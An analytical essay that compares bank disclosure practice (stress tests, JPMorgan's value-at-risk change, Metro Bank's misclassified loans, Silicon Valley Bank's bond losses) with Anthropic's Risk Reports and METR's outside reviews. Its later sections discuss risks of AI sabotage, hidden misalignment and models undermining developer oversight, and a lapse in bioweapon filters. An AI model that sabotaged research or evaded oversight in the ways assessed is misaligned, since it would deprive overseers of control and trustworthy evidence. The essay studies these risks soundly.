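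Supervisors without that backing have a reason to find small capital shortfalls. In 2010, a harsh result could have left a European government with a bill it couldn't pay. By March 2011 the Irish authorities had the opposite incentive, because only a pessimistic figure would persuade lenders that the worst losses had been disclosed. The Central Bank called the basis for its figure "exceptionally conservative" in *Remarks by Governor Honohan at the Publication of Capital and Liquidity Results*. So a supervisor's estimate can also be biased, in either direction.

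It is hard to tell how much the published detail helped restore confidence, since 24 billion euros of new capital would have reassured lenders even without the tables. But the detail made the supervisor accountable afterwards. In March 2013 the Central Bank published its *PCAR 2011 Review*, which compared the projections with what had happened at the banks up to June 2012.

### The case against publishing

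Goldstein and Sapra favour publishing stress tests on balance, but they take the costs more seriously than most supporters do. The most alarming is a run. A creditor deciding whether to keep lending to a bank cares about the bank's health and also about what other creditors will do, because a mass withdrawal could sink even a sound bank. A published result is useful for predicting both, while the creditor's own research only helps with the first. In the model that Goldstein and Sapra use, by Morris and Shin, the weight a creditor puts on private research is:

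β(1 − r) / (β(1 − r) + α)

Here β is the precision of the private research, α is the precision of the supervisor's published result, and r is how much the creditor cares about matching the others. If the two sources are equally precise and r is zero, each gets half the weight. If r is 0.8, private research gets a sixth. A mistake in the published result would then push nearly all creditors in the same direction, even if many of them had evidence that the result was wrong.

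There is some evidence that lenders behave like this. In 1998 Argentina's public credit registry opened its records on 540,000 small borrowers, whose credit assessments had been private until then. Goldstein and Sapra cite a study by Hertzberg and colleagues, which found that lenders who already had bad news about a borrower, and so learned nothing new from the change, cut credit once they knew that other lenders would see the news too.

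This is a good reason to check a result carefully before publishing it and to announce the remedy at the same time, but a weaker reason to withhold the result. Creditors abandoned the Irish banks after supervisors had published a reassuring result, so avoiding bad news didn't prevent the run.

Window-dressing is a more ordinary problem. A bank that knows the test is coming can sell the assets that would score badly, or make loans that look good this year instead of better ones that pay off later. If the test is the same every year, banks will learn the supervisor's model and may stop maintaining independent models of their own, which would leave them all with the same blind spots. Goldstein and Sapra therefore advise supervisors not to reveal the full model. Withholding it makes the result harder for outsiders to check, so as a compromise they suggest publishing each bank's exposures in detail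 so that investors can do their own analysis. An annual test is much easier to game than BlackRock's assessment of the Irish banks, which had little chance to prepare because BlackRock assessed loans they had already made.

Publication can also make supervisors worse informed, because they learn from market prices. Citigroup's collapsing share price in November 2008, for example, helped to prompt its rescue. Traders look for information because they can profit from knowing something that others don't. If the supervisor publishes its findings, traders lose some of that advantage, and the supervisor may learn little from prices beyond what it has just announced. Goldstein and Sapra note that publication can also have the opposite effect, because traders who face less uncertainty may bet more heavily on what they do know. They conclude that a supervisor can safely publish information that traders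 could not have discovered themselves. Loss estimates based on confidential loan files seem to qualify.

Publishing a supervisor's judgement can also stop banks from insuring each other against bad luck. Suppose a bank fails if its assets are worth less than 1, and two banks have assets worth 1.2 and 0.9. If nobody knows which bank is which, they can agree to share, and each ends up with 1.05. If a supervisor first reveals who has the 0.9, the other bank will refuse and the weak one fails. But if the assets are worth 1.1 and 0.7, sharing leaves both below 1, so no deal is possible without some disclosure to identify the bank worth saving. Goldstein and Sapra conclude that supervisors should publish more in bad times than in good times. That fits the American and Irish tests, but it counts against publishing a figure like the P2R even in calm years, as the ECB does.

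Many of these problems are smaller if supervisors publish only totals for the whole banking system, as Goldstein and Sapra suggest. They admit that this loses the discipline on individual banks. The Basel Committee's anonymous charts of 2013 had the same drawback.

Economists disagree about how good a supervisor's information should be before it publishes. Goldstein and Sapra favour publication only when the results are precise, because creditors will overreact to them. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, concludes nearly the opposite, that publication is best when the supervisor's own model is relatively inaccurate. In that analysis, confidentiality is meant to get banks to talk frankly, and the supervisor rewards their frankness with leniency. A supervisor with a poor model depends more on what banks tell it, so it presumably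 has to be more lenient. If the model is poor enough, the supervisor does better to publish and require more capital than is strictly necessary.

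## Three times outsiders punished a bank over a published figure

Event studies average the reaction to many routine reports, and the average can hide the rare case in which a published figure seriously harms a bank. This happened to JPMorgan Chase in 2012, Metro Bank in 2019 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Each time, the news came in an ordinary company announcement rather than a Pillar 3 report, but the figures concerned risk and capital, and outsiders reacted far more strongly than they normally do to Pillar 3 reports.

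### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank didn't need for lending. Traders in its London office also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs what happened from recorded phone calls and nearly 90,000 documents. The portfolio's net size, measured by the debt that the contracts covered, rose from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

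JPMorgan measured the office's risk by value-at-risk, which it defined as the loss it expected the office to exceed on about five trading days in 100. To calculate it, the bank estimated what the office's current positions would have gained or lost on each of the previous 264 trading days, and averaged the 33 worst results.

In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets (RWA). The head of credit trading proposed getting $7 billion of the planned $13 billion reduction from changes to risk models, and only $2 billion from the more obvious method of selling risky positions. A new value-at-risk model was the smallest of the model changes, worth about $0.5 billion.

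Replacing the model became more urgent in January, when the office exceeded its own value-at-risk limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days. Risk managers told Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, that a new model would soon cut the office's figure by 44%, and he approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The new model, first used for 27 January, lowered the office's value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million for the same positions. The bank didn't lower the office's limit to match, so the traders had room to buy more.

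The bank had a respectable case for changing the model. Patrick Hagan, who designed the new one, pointed out that losses had not exceeded the old model's estimate on any day in the previous year. If the old model had been correct, losses would have exceeded its estimate on 12 or 13 days. The chance of that never happening would be less than one in 300,000 if days were independent, so the old model probably did overstate risk in 2011.

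But the new model was a poor replacement. Hagan had never designed a value-at-risk model before, and he told the subcommittee that the head of credit trading had rushed him. The bank's reviewers found problems but approved the model before anyone fixed them. The model relied on staff entering data by hand, and the bank later found errors in its formulas.

On 6 April, newspapers reported that a JPMorgan trader's positions were distorting credit markets. When an analyst asked where the bank disclosed these positions, its head of investor relations pointed to the annual report, which gave the office's average value-at-risk for 2011 as $57 million. On 13 April the bank published an average of $67 million for the first quarter, within a few million of the previous quarter's figure, and didn't mention the new model. A reader would naturally have concluded that the office was taking about as much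 risk as before, although its derivatives portfolio had tripled.

On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and raised the first-quarter figure to $129 million. In a footnote to the filing, the bank said only that the method was consistent with the one used in 2011, but Dimon told investors on a call that the bank now considered the new model inadequate. He also announced that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the end of March.

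### What the market was punishing

JPMorgan's shares fell from $40.74 on 10 May to $33.93 a week later, a drop of 17%. With about 3.8 billion shares outstanding, this took roughly $26 billion off the bank's value, 13 times the loss it had announced. Part of the fall came from a weak week for shares in general, and part from investors expecting further losses. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, but that is only a quarter of the fall in the bank's value, so investors had probably also lost confidence in its claim to be unusually good at managing risk.

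Nobody can separate the effect of the corrected value-at-risk from that of the loss, because the bank announced both on the same day. The correction did get investors' attention, and analysts asked when the bank had changed models, how long it had tested the new one and whether the old one would have revealed the problem earlier.

They had asked few such questions in April because they saw nothing unusual in the published figure. The bank's lead examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), its main regulator, told the subcommittee that he would ignore a move from $69 million to $67 million but would ask about a jump to $129 million. The April figure looked normal because the new model had halved the measured risk, which offset a large increase in the risk the traders were taking.

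US securities rules already required a company that published value-at-risk to disclose and explain changes to its model, so the omission wasn't due to a gap in the rules. The RWA change statements that Basel later introduced wouldn't have helped much, because a $0.5 billion reduction would have been hard to spot among more than a trillion dollars of risk-weighted assets unless the bank listed it separately.

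Telling a supervisor about the change didn't help either. In January, JPMorgan sent the OCC internal notices that described the new model and its expected effect, and the OCC asked no questions. Disclosing a change of method isn't enough unless a reader also finds the change suspicious.

Among outsiders, only other traders noticed anything. Some saw that one buyer was moving prices across the market. Those who had traded directly with the office also found that it valued the same contracts more favourably than JPMorgan's own investment bank did. The valuations affected how much collateral each side owed the other, and the resulting disputes peaked at $690 million. These firms had a figure they could check and money that depended on it, which is what Pillar 3 relies on its readers having. But they got the figure by trading with the bank, not from anything it published.

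### A backtest needs honest losses

The favourable valuations also made the obvious test of the new model, comparing its estimates with the office's reported daily losses, too lenient. In late January the traders began valuing their contracts towards the favourable end of the range of market prices instead of near the middle, and they did so increasingly over the next two months. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, when mid-range prices would have shown $593 million.

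On 10 April the office first reported a loss of $6 million for the day. Ninety minutes later, after two traders had argued about it, the office raised the figure to $400 million. The subcommittee puts the final figure at $415 million, about six times what the new model implied and more than twice the old model's estimate of $192 million from a few days earlier. Part of the loss may have built up over previous weeks, so the comparison may overstate both models' errors. But it still suggests that the restored figure was no guide to how much the portfolio could lose.

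The hidden losses led to a second correction in July, when the bank restated its first-quarter accounts and reduced net income by $459 million (JPMorgan Chase, 2012). The US securities regulator, the SEC, later found that the bank had not detected the full loss in time partly because its controls were ineffective. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to four American and British regulators.

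### Metro Bank puts loans in the wrong category

Metro Bank, a British high-street bank, used the standardised approach, so its capital requirement didn't depend on its own estimates of default. But it still had to sort its loans into the regulator's categories, and it put some in the wrong ones. Credit Connect's *PRA fines Metro Bank £5.3m over reporting failures* (2021) identifies these as loans to professional buy-to-let landlords and loans secured on commercial property. The mistakes went back to May 2016.

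Suppose a bank lends £1 million against an office building. If the loan meets certain conditions, it gets a weight of 50% and adds £500,000 to RWA. If it fails one of them, the weight is 100% and the loan adds the full £1 million. A bank that wrongly applied the 50% weight to £1.8 billion of such loans would understate its RWA by £900 million, without using a model.

Metro added about £900 million to its RWA on 23 January 2019, according to Financial Reporter's *PRA fines Metro Bank £5.4m*. The corrected total was about £8.9 billion, so the bank had been leaving out roughly a tenth. With an error of that size, a bank whose true capital ratio was 13% would report about 14.5%.

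Metro's shares fell by more than a third that day, which looks out of proportion to the error. An extra £900 million of RWA requires £72 million of capital at the basic minimum of 8%, and £144 million at twice that rate. Metro later raised £375 million from its shareholders. Credit Connect attributes the whole amount to the errors, but the bank was also growing fast and needed capital for new lending.

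Shareholders had several reasons to sell. They now expected the bank to issue new shares, which would dilute their own. The announcement was also a trading update that included other business news, so the error may not explain all of the fall. But a bank that has misread simple categories for more than two years may well have made other mistakes, and doubt about its other figures lowers its value by more than £72 million.

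The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, apparently spotted the problem first. An investor would have had little chance of doing so, because even a full breakdown of Metro's loans by risk weight would have shown only how much lending the bank had weighted at 50%, not whether each loan met the conditions. A supervisor or auditor with the loan files could have checked. An audit of Pillar 3 figures ought to catch this kind of mistake, because the rulebook sets the correct category for a loan but not the correct probability of default.

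The error also weakens one of the Basel Committee's answers to doubts about models. The output floor and the comparison templates both use standardised RWA as a benchmark, which is reliable only if the bank classifies its loans correctly.

### Two fines for one mistake

Metro's regulators took much longer to respond than the stock market. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2021), the bank broke two of the regulator's fundamental rules between May 2016 and January 2019. The rules require a bank to act with due skill, care and diligence, and to organise and control its affairs responsibly. The regulator fined Metro £5,376,000, reduced from £7,680,000 because the bank settled early.

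A year later the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces the rules for listed companies, imposed a fine almost twice as large, £10,002,300, for publishing misleading information (*Final Notice*, 2022). In October 2018 Metro had published an RWA figure that it knew was wrong, without telling investors it was under review. The FCA also announced action against the bank's former chief executive and chief financial officer (*FCA fines Metro Bank PLC £10 million and publishes Decision Notices*).

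The fines were trivial compared with the fall in the bank's market value. Shareholders reacted when the bank published the correct figure in January 2019, whereas the FCA fined it for having published the wrong one three months earlier.

Regulators also tried to make other banks more careful. The Bank of England's *PRA fines Metro Bank £5,376,000 for failing in its regulatory reporting governance* lists letters that supervisors sent to bank chief executives in October 2019 and September 2021 about the reliability of regulatory reporting. Other banks had good reason to read the letters after seeing what happened to Metro's shares, so it's hard to separate the letters' effect from the market's.

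### Silicon Valley Bank's published losses

Silicon Valley Bank's figures were correct. Its deposits roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as technology start-ups raised money and left it in the bank. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low, and then rates rose sharply in 2022.

A bond loses value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. If a bank held $100 million of bonds that paid 1.5% a year for another seven years, and similar new bonds paid 4.5%, its bonds would sell for about $82 million. The bank would still get its $100 million back if it waited seven years, so accounting rules let a bank that intends to hold bonds to maturity record them at cost, as long as it also publishes their market value.

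Silicon Valley Bank did publish the unrealised loss on these bonds. Its quarterly filing in November 2022 showed a loss of nearly $16 billion at the end of September, about the same as the bank's entire equity. Its annual report in February 2023 showed that the bonds had cost $91 billion and were worth $76 billion, a loss of about $15 billion against equity of about $16 billion. The bank's headline capital ratio, about 12%, excluded the loss.

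A few short sellers and commentators did make the comparison publicly that winter. Shareholders also seem to have been somewhat concerned, since the shares lost about two-thirds of their value during 2022. But much of that fall probably reflected the slump in the technology industry, and it didn't lead the bank to repair its balance sheet in time.

Ignoring the loss was defensible as long as depositors stayed. A bank that pays almost nothing on its deposits can profit from bonds that yield 1.5%, and it doesn't have to sell them. The loss was dangerous because deposit insurance covered only about a tenth of the money, which was also published. If the uninsured depositors left, the bank would have to sell the bonds and take the loss.

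On 8 March 2023 the bank announced it had sold about $21 billion of other securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise more than $2 billion of new capital. The loss was much smaller than the one already in its accounts. But the sale suggested that the bank needed cash, which made it much harder to believe it could hold its remaining bonds for years. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and had asked for far more by the following morning. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

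### Why depositors ran instead of asking for more interest

A start-up might have $10 million in a bank, of which insurance covers $250,000. If it thinks the bank has a 1% chance of failing, and that uninsured depositors would then lose 10%, its expected loss is $9,750. A bondholder facing the same risk could ask for another 0.1 percentage points of interest. The start-up's only practical choices are to stay or leave, because a slightly higher rate would be little compensation for losing access to the money it needs to pay its staff, and moving that money costs almost nothing.

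Depositors also have more reason to leave as others do, because withdrawals force the bank to sell assets and realise its losses. Many of the bank's customers had the same investors and talked to each other constantly, so they could reach the same conclusion within hours. Goldstein and Sapra worried that publishing stress tests could cause this kind of herd behaviour. But the damaging figures had been public for four months and did not cause a run until March, when each depositor had reason to think the others were now paying attention.

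The supervisors had seen more than the depositors but also acted too slowly. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement" but also faulted its own supervisors. It concluded that they had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not acted forcefully enough on the weaknesses they did find. It counted 31 open supervisory findings at the bank, all of them confidential, which was about three times as many as at similar banks.

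Shearman's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Federal Reserve released a large amount of this confidential material with its review, seven weeks after the bank failed. Publishing the findings earlier might have made depositors leave while the bank still had time to raise capital, or it might just have started the run earlier. An earlier run seems at least as likely, because so much uninsured money could leave in a day.

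The rescue then weakened depositors' incentive to read a bank's disclosures next time. On 12 March the US government promised to protect all the bank's deposits, including uninsured ones. Companies that had read nothing and left their money in the bank got all of it back, just like those that had withdrawn theirs.

### Late and all at once

The table shows when each problem began, when an outsider could first have learned of it from the bank, and when outsiders reacted.

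| | Problem began | Bank disclosed it | Outsiders reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's new model | 27 January 2012 | 10 May 2012 | Within days |
| Metro Bank's loan categories | May 2016 | 23 January 2019 | The same day |
| Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses | During 2022 | November 2022 at the latest | 9 March 2023 |

Outsiders reacted fastest to corrections. A correction is easy to understand because it puts a new number beside an old one that readers had relied on, and it casts doubt on the bank's other numbers too. Silicon Valley Bank's losses were harder to interpret, because a reader had to compare the bonds with the equity, notice how few deposits were insured, and guess what other depositors would do. Readers couldn't analyze JPMorgan's new model until the bank revealed it.

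If investors punish corrections more reliably than errors, a bank has a reason to delay correcting itself. Metro published a figure it knew was wrong and waited three months to fix it. JPMorgan found faults in its new model within days of the April filing but didn't disclose them for almost another month. An AI developer that discovers a mistake in its risk report could have the same reason to delay. Penalties for knowingly leaving a wrong figure uncorrected, like the FCA's, reduce the benefit of waiting, but a fine four years later may do little to deter anyone facing an immediate collapse in the share price.

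The steady pressure that Pillar 3's designers hoped for would have had to start in 2021 for Silicon Valley Bank, when the bank was still buying the bonds and could have bought shorter-term ones. It would have had to start in February 2012 for JPMorgan, while the traders were still building their positions. By the time investors reacted, JPMorgan had stopped the trading and gone back to the old model. Metro is the best example of pressure that led to something useful, because the bank raised capital afterwards, but supervisors were demanding that it meet its requirements anyway.

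These are also three of the most dramatic cases, so they are little evidence of how often outsiders punish a bank for a bad figure. None of the 36 euro-area banks that republished their Pillar 3 reports for 2024 is known to have suffered anything like Metro's fall. Most of those mistakes were probably harmless, but Metro's correction meant that the bank had less capital than investors thought. They can't have punished it simply for making a correction, and they could see that it had less capital without reading a Pillar 3 report.

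## Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's outside assessments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes Risk Reports that are probably the closest thing in AI to a bank's Pillar 3 disclosures. They come out every few months, cover the company's models together and rate each kind of catastrophic risk. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments after seeing non-public evidence, so readers can compare Anthropic's own ratings with an informed outside opinion.

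Anthropic tried the idea in 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not fully negligible. They published the report with an internal review and one by METR. METR (2025) received the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, and questioned key employees. It acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

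The reports became regular because Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the decision involved more subjective judgement than the company liked (Anthropic, 2026). Its policy at the time required a detailed argument about misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend, once a model crossed that threshold. Anthropic therefore promised a sabotage report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The first, on Claude Opus 4.6, came out on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and made Risk Reports part of it.

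### What a Risk Report has to contain

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on its coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. At a minimum, that includes any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research.

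A dangerous model could appear between reports, so Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For an internal model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. In April 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, with sections on monitoring, security and the ways the model might cause harm.

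For each threat, a Risk Report must give evidence of what the models can do and how they behave, describe the safeguards and their effectiveness, and assess the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must also approve it.

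Each report must also cover changes to the safeguards described in the last report, missed safety goals, and any decision since the last report to start using a risky new model internally. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to compare its earlier ratings with what happened afterwards, whereas template CR9 requires banks to do this with their probabilities of default. The policy also doesn't set a scale for the ratings, so Anthropic can call a risk "very low" without defining the term.

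Anthropic may redact text for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It must disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and any of them could object if the public version were misleading. That is a useful check, but outsiders can't see how well it works.

### When an outsider must review the report

Anthropic describes outside review of its Risk Reports as an experiment that it hopes to turn into a regular practice. Its policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

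A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the current threshold for automated AI research. This can happen if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. It can also happen if the pace of AI progress doubles, to two years of progress in one, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If better algorithms and more computing power each normally brought a threefold gain per year, models would normally improve in a year as much as they would from nine times the computing power. At double the pace, they would improve as much as they would from 81 times the computing power.

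The July version of the policy clarified that steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration and has been hard to define. The reasoning is sensible, but it leaves the company to decide both where the threshold lies and whether a model has crossed it.

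A report counts as significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the responsible scaling officer, the board or the Trust can decide that a report meets this definition. Outside review is required only when the report is significantly redacted and the model reaches the threshold, so a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold doesn't need it.

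The definition of a redaction has another gap, because it covers what Anthropic removes from a report but not evidence that Anthropic never included. The section of the February report that METR reviewed contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey whose questions Anthropic hadn't published.

The Trust can ask for a review even when the two conditions don't hold, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they shouldn't depend entirely on work from AI developers. The policy also provides for an outside party to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the ratings were right.

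### A rating that rested on sixteen employees

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new policy. It rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". It rated the risks from sabotage by AI models and from the production of known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated novel chemical or biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

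METR had already reviewed the separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found the evidence generally clear but said more analysis would help in places. Anthropic gave METR a version that included five passages withheld from the public. Anthropic was revising the report at the time, so METR (2026) published one review of the original and another that took the expected changes into account.

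METR's review of the automated-research section was much more critical. In that section, Anthropic argues that AI able to do nearly all the work of research might speed up technology fast enough to upset the balance of power or leave humans unable to control AI. It says Opus 4.6 can't yet do nearly all the work of AI research, the field Anthropic knows best and treats as an early indicator for others. Anthropic therefore considers the risk very low.

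Most of Anthropic's tests could no longer support the claim about Opus 4.6. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. It solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems, which is a limitation, but only in programming. Anthropic's plots suggested that AI progress had been steady over the past year, but Anthropic had low confidence in them.

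The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software around it. According to the Risk Report, none of the 16 thought so. They said the model couldn't manage a vague task for a week by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

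METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 30% and one who put it at one in a million would both have had to choose that answer, so even a unanimous result does not show that the risk is very low.

The sample was also small. If a tenth of Anthropic's technical staff believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time. METR treated this as a minor issue, which seems right, because asking 160 people the same question would still leave the chance that the model met the threshold anywhere between zero and 50%.

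The result wasn't unanimous at first either. Five of the 16 gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but Anthropic didn't contact those who gave the lowest answer, so the follow-up could correct only answers that were too high. METR saw summaries of the five conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.

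One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted the response as a "no". METR thought it would be more accurate to report that 15 people had put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one hadn't answered. Only one response was in dispute, but the survey's most impressive result was its unanimity.

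### What a careful reader could have found alone

METR's criticisms didn't all depend on its special access. The table lists the main ones, with METR's view of their seriousness.

| Problem | METR's view | Where an outsider could have found it |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers any chance below 50% | Significant | Partly in the Risk Report, which gives the 50% cut-off but not the answer options |
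| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | The Risk Report and METR's earlier published research |
| The report doesn't argue that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | The Risk Report |
| AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it | Significant | The Risk Report |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | The Risk Report |
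| Anthropic followed up only with the five who gave higher answers | Minor | The system card for Opus 4.6 |
| One of the five never directly answered | Significant | Private correspondence |
| The survey's title and wording might encourage low answers | Minor | Private correspondence |
| The survey specified "modest" software improvements, but the report left out the word | Minor | Private correspondence |

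A careful outsider could therefore have worked out most of METR's case. The fourth problem is probably the most important, and no data is needed to find it. If AI ran every experiment while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously without the full automation that Anthropic was trying to rule out.

Outsiders needed private access to learn that one of the published results was wrong. Like a standard Pillar 3 template, the public text let them question the method but not check the count. METR also received some reassuring evidence privately, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes, but thought that even this didn't establish that the risk was very low.

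METR accepted the rating anyway, because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated research in a dangerous field. That is good evidence, but some of it didn't exist when Anthropic published the rating. The review came too late to inform the original decision to release the model. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rejected the conclusion.

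METR again published two versions of its assessment, and it recommends reading the original. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscounted response and the missing "modest", so it no longer counts them against the report, but it describes both in an appendix. This is a sensible way to handle corrections, because readers of either version can see what was wrong with the uncorrected report.

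Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact sensitive information, though METR could have disclosed any redactions. Anthropic used neither power, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR still wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future. METR published the sentence "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", so the veto can't have made it very timid, but nobody outside can tell whether an earlier draft was harsher. The formal review process in Anthropic's policy is stricter and lets reviewers publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

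### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, 30 days after its coverage date of 15 July, the maximum allowed. The most capable model it covered was Model 2, an unreleased model slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release the model.

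The main change was in the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which rose from "very low" to "low". According to a news story on Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the higher rating because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It had also become less confident in its assessment of automated research.

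Choosing the more cautious rating was reasonable, and a developer that only wanted to look safe would not have done it. Bank supervisors similarly add margins to a model when its data are poor. But the published argument didn't determine the published rating. A reader who accepted every step might arrive at "very low" and would have to trust Anthropic's judgement that a more cautious rating was warranted.

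It is also hard to tell how large the change was, because six months earlier, in February, Anthropic had used both "low" and "very low" for the same risks in the same document. It described the risk from automated research as "low for the time being" in one passage and "very low" a few pages later. In the summary, it called all four risks low, including the three it had just rated very low.

### Risk as a sum of named terms

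The August report did set out its argument about misalignment in a form closer to a calculation. In outline:

Total risk = known misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + routes to harm that Anthropic hasn't listed + deliberately engineered misalignment

Known misalignment is behaviour that Anthropic has already observed. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment would appear only in some. The first three terms cover harm that arises without anyone intending it, through eight listed routes, such as damage to safety research or to the decisions of a government. Anthropic argues that the last two terms are low. It breaks each of the first three into factors:

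Risk from one kind of misalignment = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × chance that safeguards fail to stop the harm

The table shows the level that Anthropic gives each factor.

| | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive and severe | Very low | No level given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent and severe | Low, combined with expected harm | Low, combined with the chance that it exists | Low |

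This breakdown makes it much easier for critics to identify exactly where they disagree. A critic can accept that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and still doubt that safeguards would catch context-dependent misalignment. The February argument about automated research had no comparable breakdown.

But readers still can't recompute the result, because the factors are given in words. For known misalignment, suppose "high" means 100% and harm is measured as a share of a full catastrophe. A reader who takes "low" to mean 10% gets a risk of 1%, while one who takes it to mean 1% gets 0.01%, a hundred times less. The Basel formula has its own problems, but two people who put in the same PD and LGD get the same answer.

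The factors also depend on each other. Much of the argument relies on the claim that Anthropic's models probably can't undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If that's true, finding no severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. But several factors are too low at once if the claim is false.

Suppose two factors are each 10% when the claim is true and 50% when it is false. Their product is 1% in the first case and 25% in the second. If there is a 5% chance that the claim is false, the overall figure is about 2.2%, more than twice the 1% we would get by assuming the claim is true. Banks have the same problem with defaults, which cluster in recessions.

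The policy did not require an outside review, because Anthropic had not concluded that any of its models crossed the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust could have asked for one anyway but hadn't, and thinks it should next time. He also complains that Anthropic concedes several of his objections in its report without changing its conclusions. The ratings are defined so loosely that it is hard to say how large a concession would be needed to change one.

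### Eleven months without the filters

The August report also disclosed a gap in Anthropic's use of classifiers, automatic filters meant to block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. This failure was unrelated to the definition of "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

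The Next Web considers this the most serious disclosure in the report, although most coverage led with the misalignment rating. That view may be right, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the danger. Contractors paid to test or train a model are not a random sample of the public, and presumably nearly all of their conversations had nothing to do with weapons. The important question is whether anyone got dangerous help, and 133 million exchanges are too many to check by hand.

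The gap existed when Anthropic published its February report. The report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and its summary listed real-time classifiers first among the protections for Anthropic's most capable models. An outsider could have questioned how well the classifiers worked, but could not have discovered that they weren't running on some of the traffic. METR didn't discover this either, because it hadn't reviewed the two sections on weapons.

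This is the same kind of error as Metro Bank's. Whether a filter was running is a factual question, like whether a commercial property loan qualifies for a 50% risk weight. An auditor with access to the logs could answer it with much less expertise than it takes to decide whether a model might have hidden goals. An outside reviewer might find more errors by checking that the safeguards described in a report exist and cover all the traffic than by arguing about the ratings.

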